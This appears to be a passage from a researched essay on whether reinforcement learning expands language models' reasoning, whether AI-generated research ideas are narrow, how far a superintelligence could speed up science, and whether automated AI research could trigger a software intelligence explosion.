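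Lucky guesses complicate this result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost always. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid argument for five of the six they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is almost useless because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. But according to *Learning from Less* (2026), Wen and colleagues marked the reasoning as well as the answer in 2025 and reached the opposite conclusion, that training expands reasoning ability.

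*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains how training can destroy an ability. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training draws eight solutions at once. All eight will fail 92% of the time. The usual method scores each solution against the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from eight failures. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and can eliminate the rare solution before the model has ever produced it in training.

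Zhou found that the losses were concentrated, as this account predicts, on problems that the base model rarely solves in one attempt but often solves in 256. When Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems where eight attempts by the base model had all failed, the model did better than one trained the ordinary way, whether given one attempt or many. This method preserves what the base model could already do, and Zhou does not claim that it adds new abilities.

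The developers of ProRL, a method that trains models for much longer than usual, replied to the pessimists that the base model sets the limit only in fields where it was already well trained. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL on 3,404 questions, allowing up to 16,384 attempts at some of them. The second version of the trained model solved 48 questions that its base model could not, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Losses outnumbered gains in every such comparison they report, across several models.

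The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the base model had solved 2,563 of the questions and left only 841 to gain. After training, the model lost about 7% of the solved questions and gained about 6% of the unsolved ones, which were presumably harder. The figures do not clearly support ProRL's developers either. Most of the gains (39 of 48) were outside mathematics, but so were most of the unsolved questions, and the model gained a similar share of the unsolved questions in mathematics and outside it.

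Wu and colleagues also measured the probability that the two models assigned to solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, for the 2024 AIME. For problems that only the base model could solve, these solutions took about 0.8 bits per token to encode with the base model. For problems that neither could solve, they took 3.1 bits, close to the figure in the example of the 10,000-token paper. Over a solution of 1,000 tokens, the difference between 0.8 and 3.1 bits makes the text less likely by a factor of about 10^700. ProRL training raised the 3.1 bits to 3.9, making these solutions even less likely.

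A model can get past its limit with outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points above the base models' average, while ordinary training had lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions can surpass its own base model, but scientists working on an open problem have no such teacher.

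### Learning to combine skills

Some of the best evidence that training can add abilities without a teacher comes from small artificial tasks, where researchers control what a model has seen. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers removed from the training set every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, or a longer form built on it. The trained model still learned to solve them. The base model could write expressions of this form but hardly ever did so for the right puzzle, even with 512 times the training budget.

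*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of functions. Reinforcement learning on chains of three functions raised a model's accuracy on unfamiliar chains of four by 37.8 points, to 42.6%. The same amount of training on single functions raised it by only 10 points. Training on chains therefore taught the model something about joining functions that training on single functions did not.

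Whether reinforcement learning produces new combinations of skills seems to depend on what the model knows beforehand. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that it did when the model had already mastered the component skills. Otherwise it only made existing successes more frequent, and the version without this training did just as well when allowed 32 attempts. The original stock of ideas sets a similar limit in Weitzman's model of growth.

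Tools may matter too. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies the number of attempts and the number of times a model may look something up during each attempt. On tasks where the model had to combine several searches, training did expand what it could solve. Most of the improvement was in how the model reasoned about what it found, rather than in how it searched.

Much of this dispute is about the difference between a solution existing in a model's space and being reachable there. The Countdown solutions existed in the base model's space, but nobody could have found them with a reasonable amount of computation until training put them within reach. For a scientist who needs the answer, that is a new ability. However, none of these experiments shows that training can produce a skill whose components the model lacks. The models are also small, mostly between 1 and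 32 billion parameters, and every problem had a known answer. In September 2026, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) still described the role of reinforcement learning in combining skills as poorly understood.

### Ideas that stay close to their sources

Research ideas are harder to score than answers to puzzles, so researchers have looked at how varied the ideas are. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They combined five language models with five prompting methods, some of which use several agents that criticise or rank one another's proposals. Each run started from the titles and abstracts of five related papers, and most of the systems could search for more papers.

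To compare the ideas with human papers, Tang and Yang used a program that converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. They could then calculate the distance between any two texts.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two texts in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
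| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were closer to one another in 11 of the 12 fields (all but mathematics) and closer to their starting papers in all 12. About 90% included a method that the starting papers lacked, but only 10.5% included a new research question. GPT-5.4, presumably the strongest of the five models, produced the narrowest range of ideas.

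The systems may have stayed close to the starting papers partly because of their instructions. The simplest prompt asked for a novel idea "grounded in the literature above", and another system had to propose work that a university laboratory could afford. The human papers used to measure distance only had to cite one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing, so some may have been about something else. The human papers had also been through months of work and review, while nobody had tried out any of the AI ideas. All the ideas from one system follow the same template, so some of their similarity may be in the wording.

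The citation scores are the weakest evidence. AI ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang gave each one the average score of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this method on human papers, the predicted and actual scores correlated at only 0.155. The overall average of 0.387 is also lower than the figure for any of the five systems (0.411 to 0.427), which is hard to reconcile.

Access to more literature can broaden or narrow the ideas a system produces. In Tang and Yang's study, the one system that could not search stayed closest to its starting papers. But Shahhosseini and colleagues cite evidence that better retrieval often makes a model's output less varied, because the model relies too heavily on what it retrieves. They also describe a system that follows links between ideas in a graph instead of looking for similar texts. It scored 3.83 for novelty, compared with 2.44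 for a model without such help. If the scores are reliable, part of the narrowing comes from treating papers with similar wording as the closest ones.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

People who judge ideas one at a time can reach the opposite conclusion about their novelty. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025). Forty-nine of them wrote ideas, and 79 reviewed a mixture of human and AI ideas without knowing which was which. The team had every idea rewritten in the same style so that the wording would not reveal its source. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.6 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale) and perhaps slightly less feasible.

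This is compatible with Tang and Yang's result, because an idea can surprise a reviewer even if the model generates it repeatedly. Si and colleagues had their system generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. The human-written ideas may also have been weak competition, since most of the writers thought of theirs on the spot.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team asked 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours on one idea and wrote a short paper, which other researchers then reviewed blind. The scores of the AI ideas fell much more than those of the human ideas, on novelty and excitement as well as effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

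The reviewers in the first study scored descriptions of experiments, and their scores poorly predicted how the experiments turned out. A system that generates thousands of proposals and keeps those that readers like best would have the same problem on a larger scale. The follow-up covered only 43 projects in one field and used models from 2024, so it is weak evidence about how good current systems' ideas would be.

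### Groups of different models

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that the remedy for narrow ideas is a group of AI agents that think differently from one another. They cite the history of stomach ulcers, where an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause and research on that explanation nearly stopped. A few dissenters kept working on it until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published strong evidence for it in 1984. If everyone had weighed the evidence in the same way, the field might have abandoned the right answer for good.

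They also rely on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. It shows that a varied group of problem solvers can do better than a group of the best individual solvers, because the best ones tend to think alike and get stuck at the same local peaks. But it assumes that wherever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, some available solver can find an improvement, and that all the solvers agree on what counts as an improvement. In research, it is often unclear whether either assumption holds.

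Singer and Garzino Demo suggest three ways to make agents differ. The easiest is to let each sample less likely tokens, and the next is to give each a different role, such as economist or political theorist. They expect the third, using agents with different designs and training data, to work best, because a single model has the same gaps in its knowledge whatever role it plays. AI agents could also disagree for a long time without the personal friction it causes among people.

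Singer and Garzino Demo report no experiment, but Tang and Yang's data allow a rough check. The average distance between two ideas was 0.570 when they came from different language models, compared with 0.554 overall and 0.599 for human papers, so mixing models closed about a third of the gap between the overall figure and the human one. This is a weak test, because the five models have similar designs and probably learned from much of the same text. Of all the systems, the one in which several agents discussed a plan produced ideas furthest from its starting papers, but those ideas were the most similar to one another. Its agents all used the same language model, so the result fits Singer and Garzino Demo's warning about role-playing.

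A more varied group also produces more bad ideas, and somebody has to reject them without rejecting correct ideas that at first seem wrong, as the bacterial theory of ulcers did. Singer and Garzino Demo say that a properly designed group would do this, but they do not explain how it would distinguish the two.

### Whether a model can leave the structure of its training data

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks language models have a more basic limit. He pictures a model as an enormous table with one row for every possible prompt and one column for every token. Each row gives the probabilities of the next token. Nobody could store the table or collect enough text to fill it, so a model learns a compressed version and estimates the missing rows from similar ones. When a user adds an example or a fact to the prompt, the model moves to another row, much as a statistician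 updates a forecast given new evidence.

Misra thinks the training data give this compressed table the structure of a set of manifolds, which are curved surfaces of much lower dimension than the space around them. A model can move along these surfaces and connect distant points on them, but it cannot create a new surface. He says no language model trained on pre-1915 physics would have produced general relativity, because Einstein had to reject the structure those texts shared.

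The claim must be that a model is too unlikely to write the necessary text, not that it is unable to, since the table gives every text some probability. That is plausible for a model that only samples from what it has learned, and Yue and colleagues' results fit it well. But the limit might not hold for a model that gets information from elsewhere, and there are at least three ways to provide it.

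Training on outcomes changes the table. The checker rewards any correct solution, even one unlike the training text, so the model can learn from its own successes as well as from what people wrote. The Countdown experiment shows that this can teach a model to use a pattern in the right place without any examples of it. But the model has to produce a correct solution before the checker can reward it, and if the probability of producing one is as low as Misra believes, that may never happen.

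Tools change the prompt but not the table. When a model runs a program or looks up a measurement, the result can lead it to a row it would not have reached alone. AlphaEvolve works this way, with prompts that steadily improve. A long series of fairly likely steps, each checked before the next, can therefore end far from anything in the training data. Misra could reply that each step still follows the old structure, but that structure would then rule out much less than his example of relativity suggests.

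Experiments can also show that the training text is wrong. Singer and Garzino Demo describe an argument by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg that a language model trained on late nineteenth-century texts would have judged powered flight impossible, as most experts did. The Wright brothers had read the experts too, but when their 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published figures predicted, they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and replaced the figures with their own. A model with access to a wind tunnel could have corrected the same figures, but it would first have needed a reason to build a glider when the literature offered little hope of success.

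However, a surprising measurement does not supply the concept that explains it. Ma and colleagues' program, for example, could usually detect that a mechanism was missing from its library but could not add it. A language model has a much larger stock of concepts to try, and it can define new ones in words. To test whether it can respond to a failed prediction by forming a concept absent from its training data, researchers would need to know what those data contain. The companies that build the strongest models do not publish their training data, so the best available test would probably use a model that is trained only on text from before a chosen date and can also run experiments.

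## How far a superintelligence could outpace human scientists

A superintelligence would by definition be better at research than the best scientists, but the definition doesn't tell us how many years of research it would save. The argument that it would quickly leave people far behind has four premises:

1. There are still useful ideas to find.
2. Thinking is the main limit on how fast people find them.
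3. A superintelligence would think faster than people and choose better what to try.
4. Testing its ideas would not hold it back.

None of these premises requires a fixed space of ideas. The premise that useful ideas remain is even more plausible if the space grows, because a fixed space can run out. Whether thinking is the main limit depends on how scientists spend their time. A searcher can choose better only if it can represent the good ideas and if known results are evidence about untried ones. Those results also determine how much testing it can avoid, because it can skip a test only if it can infer the outcome.

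Whether the space of ideas is fixed matters more for forecasts that give a number than for those that don't. A forecast of "a century of progress in ten years" assumes that machines would find roughly what people would have found, only sooner. If each discovery changes what there is to find next, machines may make different discoveries, and it would be hard to say how many years of human progress those equal.

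### What three frames of a falling apple could teach

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that scientists learn only a tiny part of what they could from their data. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person has an IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to flicker, one each second. After six weeks people have recorded about four million bits. Physicists and codebreakers narrow the explanations to two, one of which is that the bits form a picture of a world with five dimensions of space. A second picture arrives ten years later and fits that explanation. After the third, people understand much of the physics of the senders' world.

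Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, the earliest frame that could reveal acceleration, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. He accepts that a single yes-or-no observation can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But about 20 such observations can pick out one theory from a million equally likely ones, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits.

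Computation also limits how much a superintelligence could learn from data. Yudkowsky measures efficiency against Solomonoff's method, which no computer can carry out exactly. A computer can run Levin's search, but far too slowly to find long programs. So people may overlook most of what their data imply, but a planet-sized machine might too.

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal calls Yudkowsky's passage about the apple wrong, or at least misleading. One problem is that near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. The frames therefore give no reason to prefer relativity to Newton's simpler theory, or to the countless other theories that differ from Newton's by as little. Yudkowsky claims only that relativity would be on the list of candidate theories. But a scientist also needs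 to know which theory on the list is right, and that requires measuring something like the orbit of Mercury.

The people in the story need more observations too. They use the second picture to rule out their main alternative, and after the third they have to make major changes to their equations. The story is also fiction, and Yudkowsky could decide how quickly they would succeed, so it makes his claim easy to imagine but isn't evidence for it.

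### Why human science may be slower than it needs to be

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) lists more practical inefficiencies. Scientists spend years at school, sleep every night, and cannot copy what they know into a colleague's head. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so a one-second thought can have no more than about 100 steps in sequence. A computer processor of 2013 could carry out about a billion steps in sequence in the same time.

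Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game to illustrate how poor communication limits a group. Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. The team played much better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won. A team of AIs could have copied its best player's skills to all the others. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and he acknowledges that this weakens the example considerably.

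Yudkowsky also thinks that adding scientists has done little to speed up science. By his estimate, the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He admits that he knows most fields only from a distance, but measurements of falling research productivity are consistent with his view.

The reason matters for a superintelligence. If most discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, a million copies of a machine would be little better than a thousand, though a faster machine would still help. If the reason is bureaucracy, or older scientists who resist new theories, machines could avoid the problem altogether. Yudkowsky mostly blames the way people organise science, but says this kind of sociology is not his field.

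He takes the fact that most laboratories close at night as evidence that thinking limits most research. If equipment were the limit, he argues, laboratories would run it around the clock, as astronomers do with large telescopes. He therefore treats astronomy and particle physics as limited mainly by instruments, mathematics as limited only by thought, and most other fields as closer to mathematics.

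This is reasonable evidence that microscopes are not scarce, but it shows much less about how far waiting for experiments to finish slows research, because cells keep dividing and mice keep ageing after everyone has gone home. A biologist who never slept could start the next experiment sooner, but the current one would take just as long.

Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to find a way around slow equipment. If it could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone, it could order custom proteins from existing laboratories and use them to build molecular machines, which would build faster tools. He joked that a few days' wait for the proteins would be like twenty thousand years to a fast enough AI.

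Part of this has since happened. AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins, but no molecular factories have followed. Yudkowsky could reply that AlphaFold is not a superintelligence and that designing a machine is harder than predicting the shape of a natural protein. But AlphaFold also depended on experiments, not computation alone, because it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

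### A smaller estimate for biology

Dario Amodei, who has a commercial interest in the subject as chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more limited case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct experiments. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

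Drawing on economics, Amodei argues that extra intelligence may achieve little when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could limit what intelligence achieves.

| Limit | Amodei's example | Whether intelligence could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time | Partly, for instance by replacing animal experiments with work on cells |
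| Lack of data | Particle physicists cannot choose between their theories | Partly, by speeding up the construction of a larger accelerator |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict the motion of three bodies in space far ahead | Hardly |
| Constraints from people | The law requires clinical trials | Partly, by improving the trials |
| Laws of physics | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

He nevertheless predicts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that the rate of these discoveries could rise at least tenfold with enough talented researchers.

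The estimate depends on the rest of biology speeding up too. If the major discoveries account for half of all progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half continues at its present pace, overall progress becomes only 5.5 times as fast. Amodei expects the other half to speed up as well, because he thinks it mostly follows from the major discoveries.

Amodei gives several reasons to think these discoveries depend on intelligence. The same few people often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck (although successful scientists also get better laboratories and students). Many of the discoveries came from small projects that few people believed in. Most do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once. Some could also have come much earlier. He says biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s, as part of the immune system of bacteria,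 but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it.

The history of CRISPR supports him only in part. Biologists noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987 but did not know what they were for. In 2005 several groups searched databases for the DNA between the repeats and found matches to viruses, which suggested a defence against infection. An experiment confirmed this in 2007, and the work that turned the system into a gene-editing tool appeared in 2012. A better thinker might have noticed the matches sooner, but only after other scientists had read the DNA of those viruses. Scientists therefore spent part of the 25 years collecting data and running experiments.

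Amodei doubts that biology could make 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and too many would have to succeed at the first attempt. He is less worried about clinical trials. Trials are often slow because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes many patients. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Designing more effective drugs would therefore shorten the trials.

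Other readers find the essay too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will remain only slightly smarter than the best people for five to ten years, without saying why it should stop there. Amodei does expect AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the other limits will matter more by then.

### What faster thinking does for one project

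Suppose a project spends 30% of its time thinking and 70% testing, and the two cannot overlap. The table shows how much faster the project becomes if a machine speeds up the thinking or reduces testing time.

| Thinking | Testing | Time the project takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | Unchanged | 73% | 1.4 times |
| Instant | Unchanged | 70% | 1.4 times |
| Instant | Halved | 35% | 2.9 times |
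| Instant | Cut to a seventh | 10% | 10 times |
| Instant | Cut to a tenth | 7% | 14 times |

Once thinking is ten times as fast, speeding it up further saves little time. To finish this project ten times as fast, the low end of Amodei's estimate, the machine would have to remove six-sevenths of the testing. The dispute about speed is therefore largely about how many tests better inference can replace.

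The 30% is an example, and the right figure must differ widely between fields. If thinking took up 99% of the time on a mathematical project, making it instant would make the project 100 times faster. In the physical sciences, thinking may take up a small share of the time. The economics newsletter Noahpinion predicts that AI will eliminate the delay between an experiment and the theory that explains it, but says this delay is typically short. Watson and Crick, for example, needed only about a year to work out the structure of DNA once they had the data.

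Noahpinion also describes a recent study in which OpenAI divided an analysis of brain genes in mice among thousands of AI agents. OpenAI estimated that the same work would have taken people several months to a year. The agents produced a list of promising leads, which still need to be tested in experiments.

A huge gain in one step of research can therefore have a modest effect on overall progress. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, as saying that the program did the equivalent of "a billion years of PhD time" in one year. AlphaFold sped up a single step, and the biologists who use its predictions still have to do the others, so biology as a whole advanced by far less.

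The example covers only the time that one project takes. Machines could also run many projects at once, and much of Amodei's estimate depends on this. Ten times as many independent projects would produce ten times as many discoveries, even if none finished sooner. But somebody would have to build enough laboratories for them, and extra projects would not help with a discovery that needs the result of the one before.

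### How many tests a better thinker could skip

How far a superintelligence could outpace human scientists would vary by field, because inference can replace far more tests in a regular landscape than in a random one. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) makes the same point in terms of a field's dimensions, the separate things one has to know to predict a result. There are high returns to "just thinking harder" in a field with only a few dimensions, but nothing can replace collecting data in a field with very many.

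Suppose a chemical's effect is the sum of contributions from 1,000 features of the molecule, each with an unknown strength. A chemist needs about 1,000 measurements to find all the strengths, even if every measurement is perfect. If the 1,000 features all reflect three underlying properties in a known way, three well-chosen measurements are enough. Without that known structure, three measurements would leave 997 unknowns, however clever the chemist is.

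Cunningham observes that many fields that looked high-dimensional have turned out to be low-dimensional. This is encouraging for a superintelligence, but we are more likely to remember the fields where somebody found a simple pattern than those where people looked and failed. Finding the three properties is also a change of representation, and it may take many measurements. Once a scientist has found them, each later molecule needs fewer measurements.

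A searcher can also replace a slow test with a quick one. Amodei points out that nobody could confirm within ten years that a treatment had doubled the human lifespan. He therefore hopes for reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurable signs in the body that would show within months whether a treatment works. But scientists would first have to show that a biomarker predicts lifespan. They could start with short-lived animals and stored blood samples from people who have since died, but they still wouldn't know whether the biomarker remained reliable under a new kind of treatment.

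### Systems that nobody can predict

Calculation cannot replace some tests, however good the theory. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues this for chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than guessing the usual weather for the time of year. Because errors grow so quickly, even much better measurements extend a forecast only slightly.

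AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* estimates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk on the table. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 244 million, so an initial error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. Launching the ball a thousand times more precisely would make only about four more bounces predictable.

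Heninger and Johnson do not claim that people are close to the limit in most tasks. They say a superintelligence could predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often it will rain in June, better than people can, though for some systems even the statistics change unpredictably. They also suggest that chaos in the brain may make people harder to manipulate, but they say it is an open question how chaotic the brain is.

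In the LessWrong discussion of the essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter replies that a capable AI would make plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable, and that it could be far better than people without being omniscient. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly accepts that chaos limits an AI's predictions but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

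Another commenter, in the forum's discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, argues that the more someone can control events, the less they need long-range forecasts. A pinball player, for example, cannot predict where the ball will be after 12 bounces, but can watch it and hit it again whenever it comes within reach.

These replies are convincing about outsmarting people, but chaos could still limit the speed of research. Scientists can discover the laws of a chaotic system without predicting its path, as they did with the equations behind the weather. But to learn what a drug will do in a chaotic part of the body, they may be unable to simulate the answer and have to run a trial. Controlling a system by watching and correcting it also requires waiting for the system to respond.

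### When more papers do not mean more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether AI might slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they cite, progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

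They do not believe that science as a whole has used up its easiest ideas, because new tools and concepts keep opening fields such as molecular biology, each with easy problems of its own. This is close to the view that the space of ideas grows. They argue instead that attention is scarce: scientists can read only so many papers, so as more are published, they turn to well-known work and overlook unfamiliar ideas. They also fear that AI will spread errors, since mistakes in using machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A model that predicts well within a wrong theory could also help that theory survive.

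One reader replied that the essay is about AI like the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts it disputes are about very different systems that do not exist yet. This is a good answer to the point about errors, since a superintelligence should make them less often than people do. It also weakens the argument about attention, because machines could read every paper and build on one another's results without waiting for people to notice them.

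But people would still have to decide which treatments to allow and which accelerators to build, unless they left those decisions to machines too. If they wanted to understand the results first, their reading speed would still limit the pace. Amodei allows for this kind of delay by including constraints from people in his list of limits.

Studies of current tools give some support to the worry that AI will narrow science. Hao and colleagues report in a 2026 *Nature* study (cited in Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system*) that AI tools increase scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science. Similarly, Tang and Yang found that AI-generated research ideas stay close to their sources. Both results describe how people use AI now, so they are weak evidence about a superintelligence.

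### What a fixed or growing space would mean for the lead

Whether the space of ideas is fixed doesn't by itself determine how much faster than people a superintelligence could make discoveries. A faster searcher can gain a large lead in a fixed space, but the lead can't last indefinitely. Suppose that a field has 1,000 useful ideas left, and that people find ten a year while a machine finds 1,000. The machine would find them all in the first year and then have nothing left to find in that field, and people would catch up after a century. The machine would still have brought every discovery forward, some by decades.

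If the distribution of value has a thin tail, the remaining ideas may also be only slightly better than those already found. Yudkowsky describes such a future, though he does not expect it. In it, engineers can build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of these AIs achieve only slightly more than one. Hardly anyone builds them because they are not worth the cost.

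If the space of ideas grows, how far a superintelligence could outpace human scientists depends on whether it can form new concepts. Suppose a machine can test every combination of the cook's 20 ingredients, about a million recipes, in a day but cannot add an ingredient. If people add one ingredient a year, the number of possible recipes doubles every year. After ten years, the machine's million recipes are only about 0.1% of the total, and people could find a better recipe than its best one even though they work much more slowly.

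A machine could gain a lasting lead over people by forming concepts faster than they do. Suppose the stock of ideas grows by 2% a year when people do the research and by 20% when the machine does. After 50 years, the people's stock is 2.7 times its original size, while the machine's is about 9,100 times. Unlike in the fixed-space example, people never catch up, because each discovery gives the machine more to build on.

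In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain responsible for forming new concepts. They think AI will be superb at exploring the adjacent possible, while scientists at their best create "new possibility spaces" by asking questions nobody has asked. Their system, Denario, identified the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity consistent, but the researchers had told it what to look for.

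This division of labour describes current systems fairly well, but Jimenez and colleagues give little reason to think it will last. In Kauffman's original idea, exploring the adjacent possible changes it, so a machine that took enough steps could arrive at concepts far from those it began with. Jimenez and colleagues accept that physical experiments may continue to set the pace in some fields. If every new concept needed a ten-year experiment before anyone could build on it, a machine could complete at most five successive steps in 50 years, however quickly it thought of them.

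## Whether AI research on AI would accelerate itself

In the examples so far, a superintelligence was faster or cleverer than people by a fixed amount. But AI research is a science too, and an AI that was good at it could make itself faster and cleverer. In 1966, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Thorstad (2022) quotes the passage in *Against the singularity hypothesis* in order to dispute it.

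Good's argument shows that the machine could redesign itself once, but not that the next redesign would come sooner. Suppose each redesign doubles the machine's speed, but the next one takes ten times as much work. Each redesign then takes five times as long as the one before, and improvement soon almost stops. Good's argument cannot rule this out because he made no assumption about whether the stock of ideas is fixed or growing.

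*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, as long as the capacity to do that work grows faster than the work required.

### The condition for an explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the condition with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two such AIs. The table shows what happens if each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and if it takes one and a half times as many.

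| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed (three times as many each time) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times as many each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress slows in the first because the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce, and speeds up in the second because that work grows more slowly than the workforce. If the work exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months. In the second case, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within eight months, so something it leaves out, such as a physical limit, would have to stop the process.

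Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a number called r to express whether the research workforce grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research. Software doubles when the same computers can do twice as much useful thinking, and r is the number of times this happens whenever the total research done so far doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed set of computers, each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

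If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in ten months before progress becomes much slower. If r is 3, the doublings take about 30, 19, 12 and 8 days, and so on, and the whole series ends within 81 days. So even without an explosion, software could improve very fast for a year.

In the model, r measures only how quickly the next idea gets harder to find, so the stock of ideas could be fixed or growing. But a constant r implies that ideas never run out. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, since there is a limit to what any computer can do. If AI researchers are already close to that limit, an explosion would end almost as soon as it began. If each discovery makes others possible, r could stay above 1 for much longer.

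### Why software might pass the threshold

It is possible to estimate r before AI research is automated, because human researchers have been improving software for decades. Forethought compares how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew, mostly using estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

| Type of software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
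| Image recognition | 1.4 (probably between 0.8 and 2.4) |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the least reliable. It is the typical yearly improvement in algorithms (28%) divided by the yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates (about 7%), and few of those people work on improving algorithms.

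Forethought then raises its estimate of r for two reasons. Other improvements, such as better prompting, multiply the gains from better training and might double r. New abilities, which efficiency figures don't measure, might double it again. The resulting best guess for r is between 1 and 4, although both adjustments are rough judgments.

A more serious problem is that computing power was also growing throughout these years. Researchers could run more experiments each year, and larger computers let them try easy ideas that nobody had been able to test before. With fixed hardware, that source of new ideas would disappear, and Forethought lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2.

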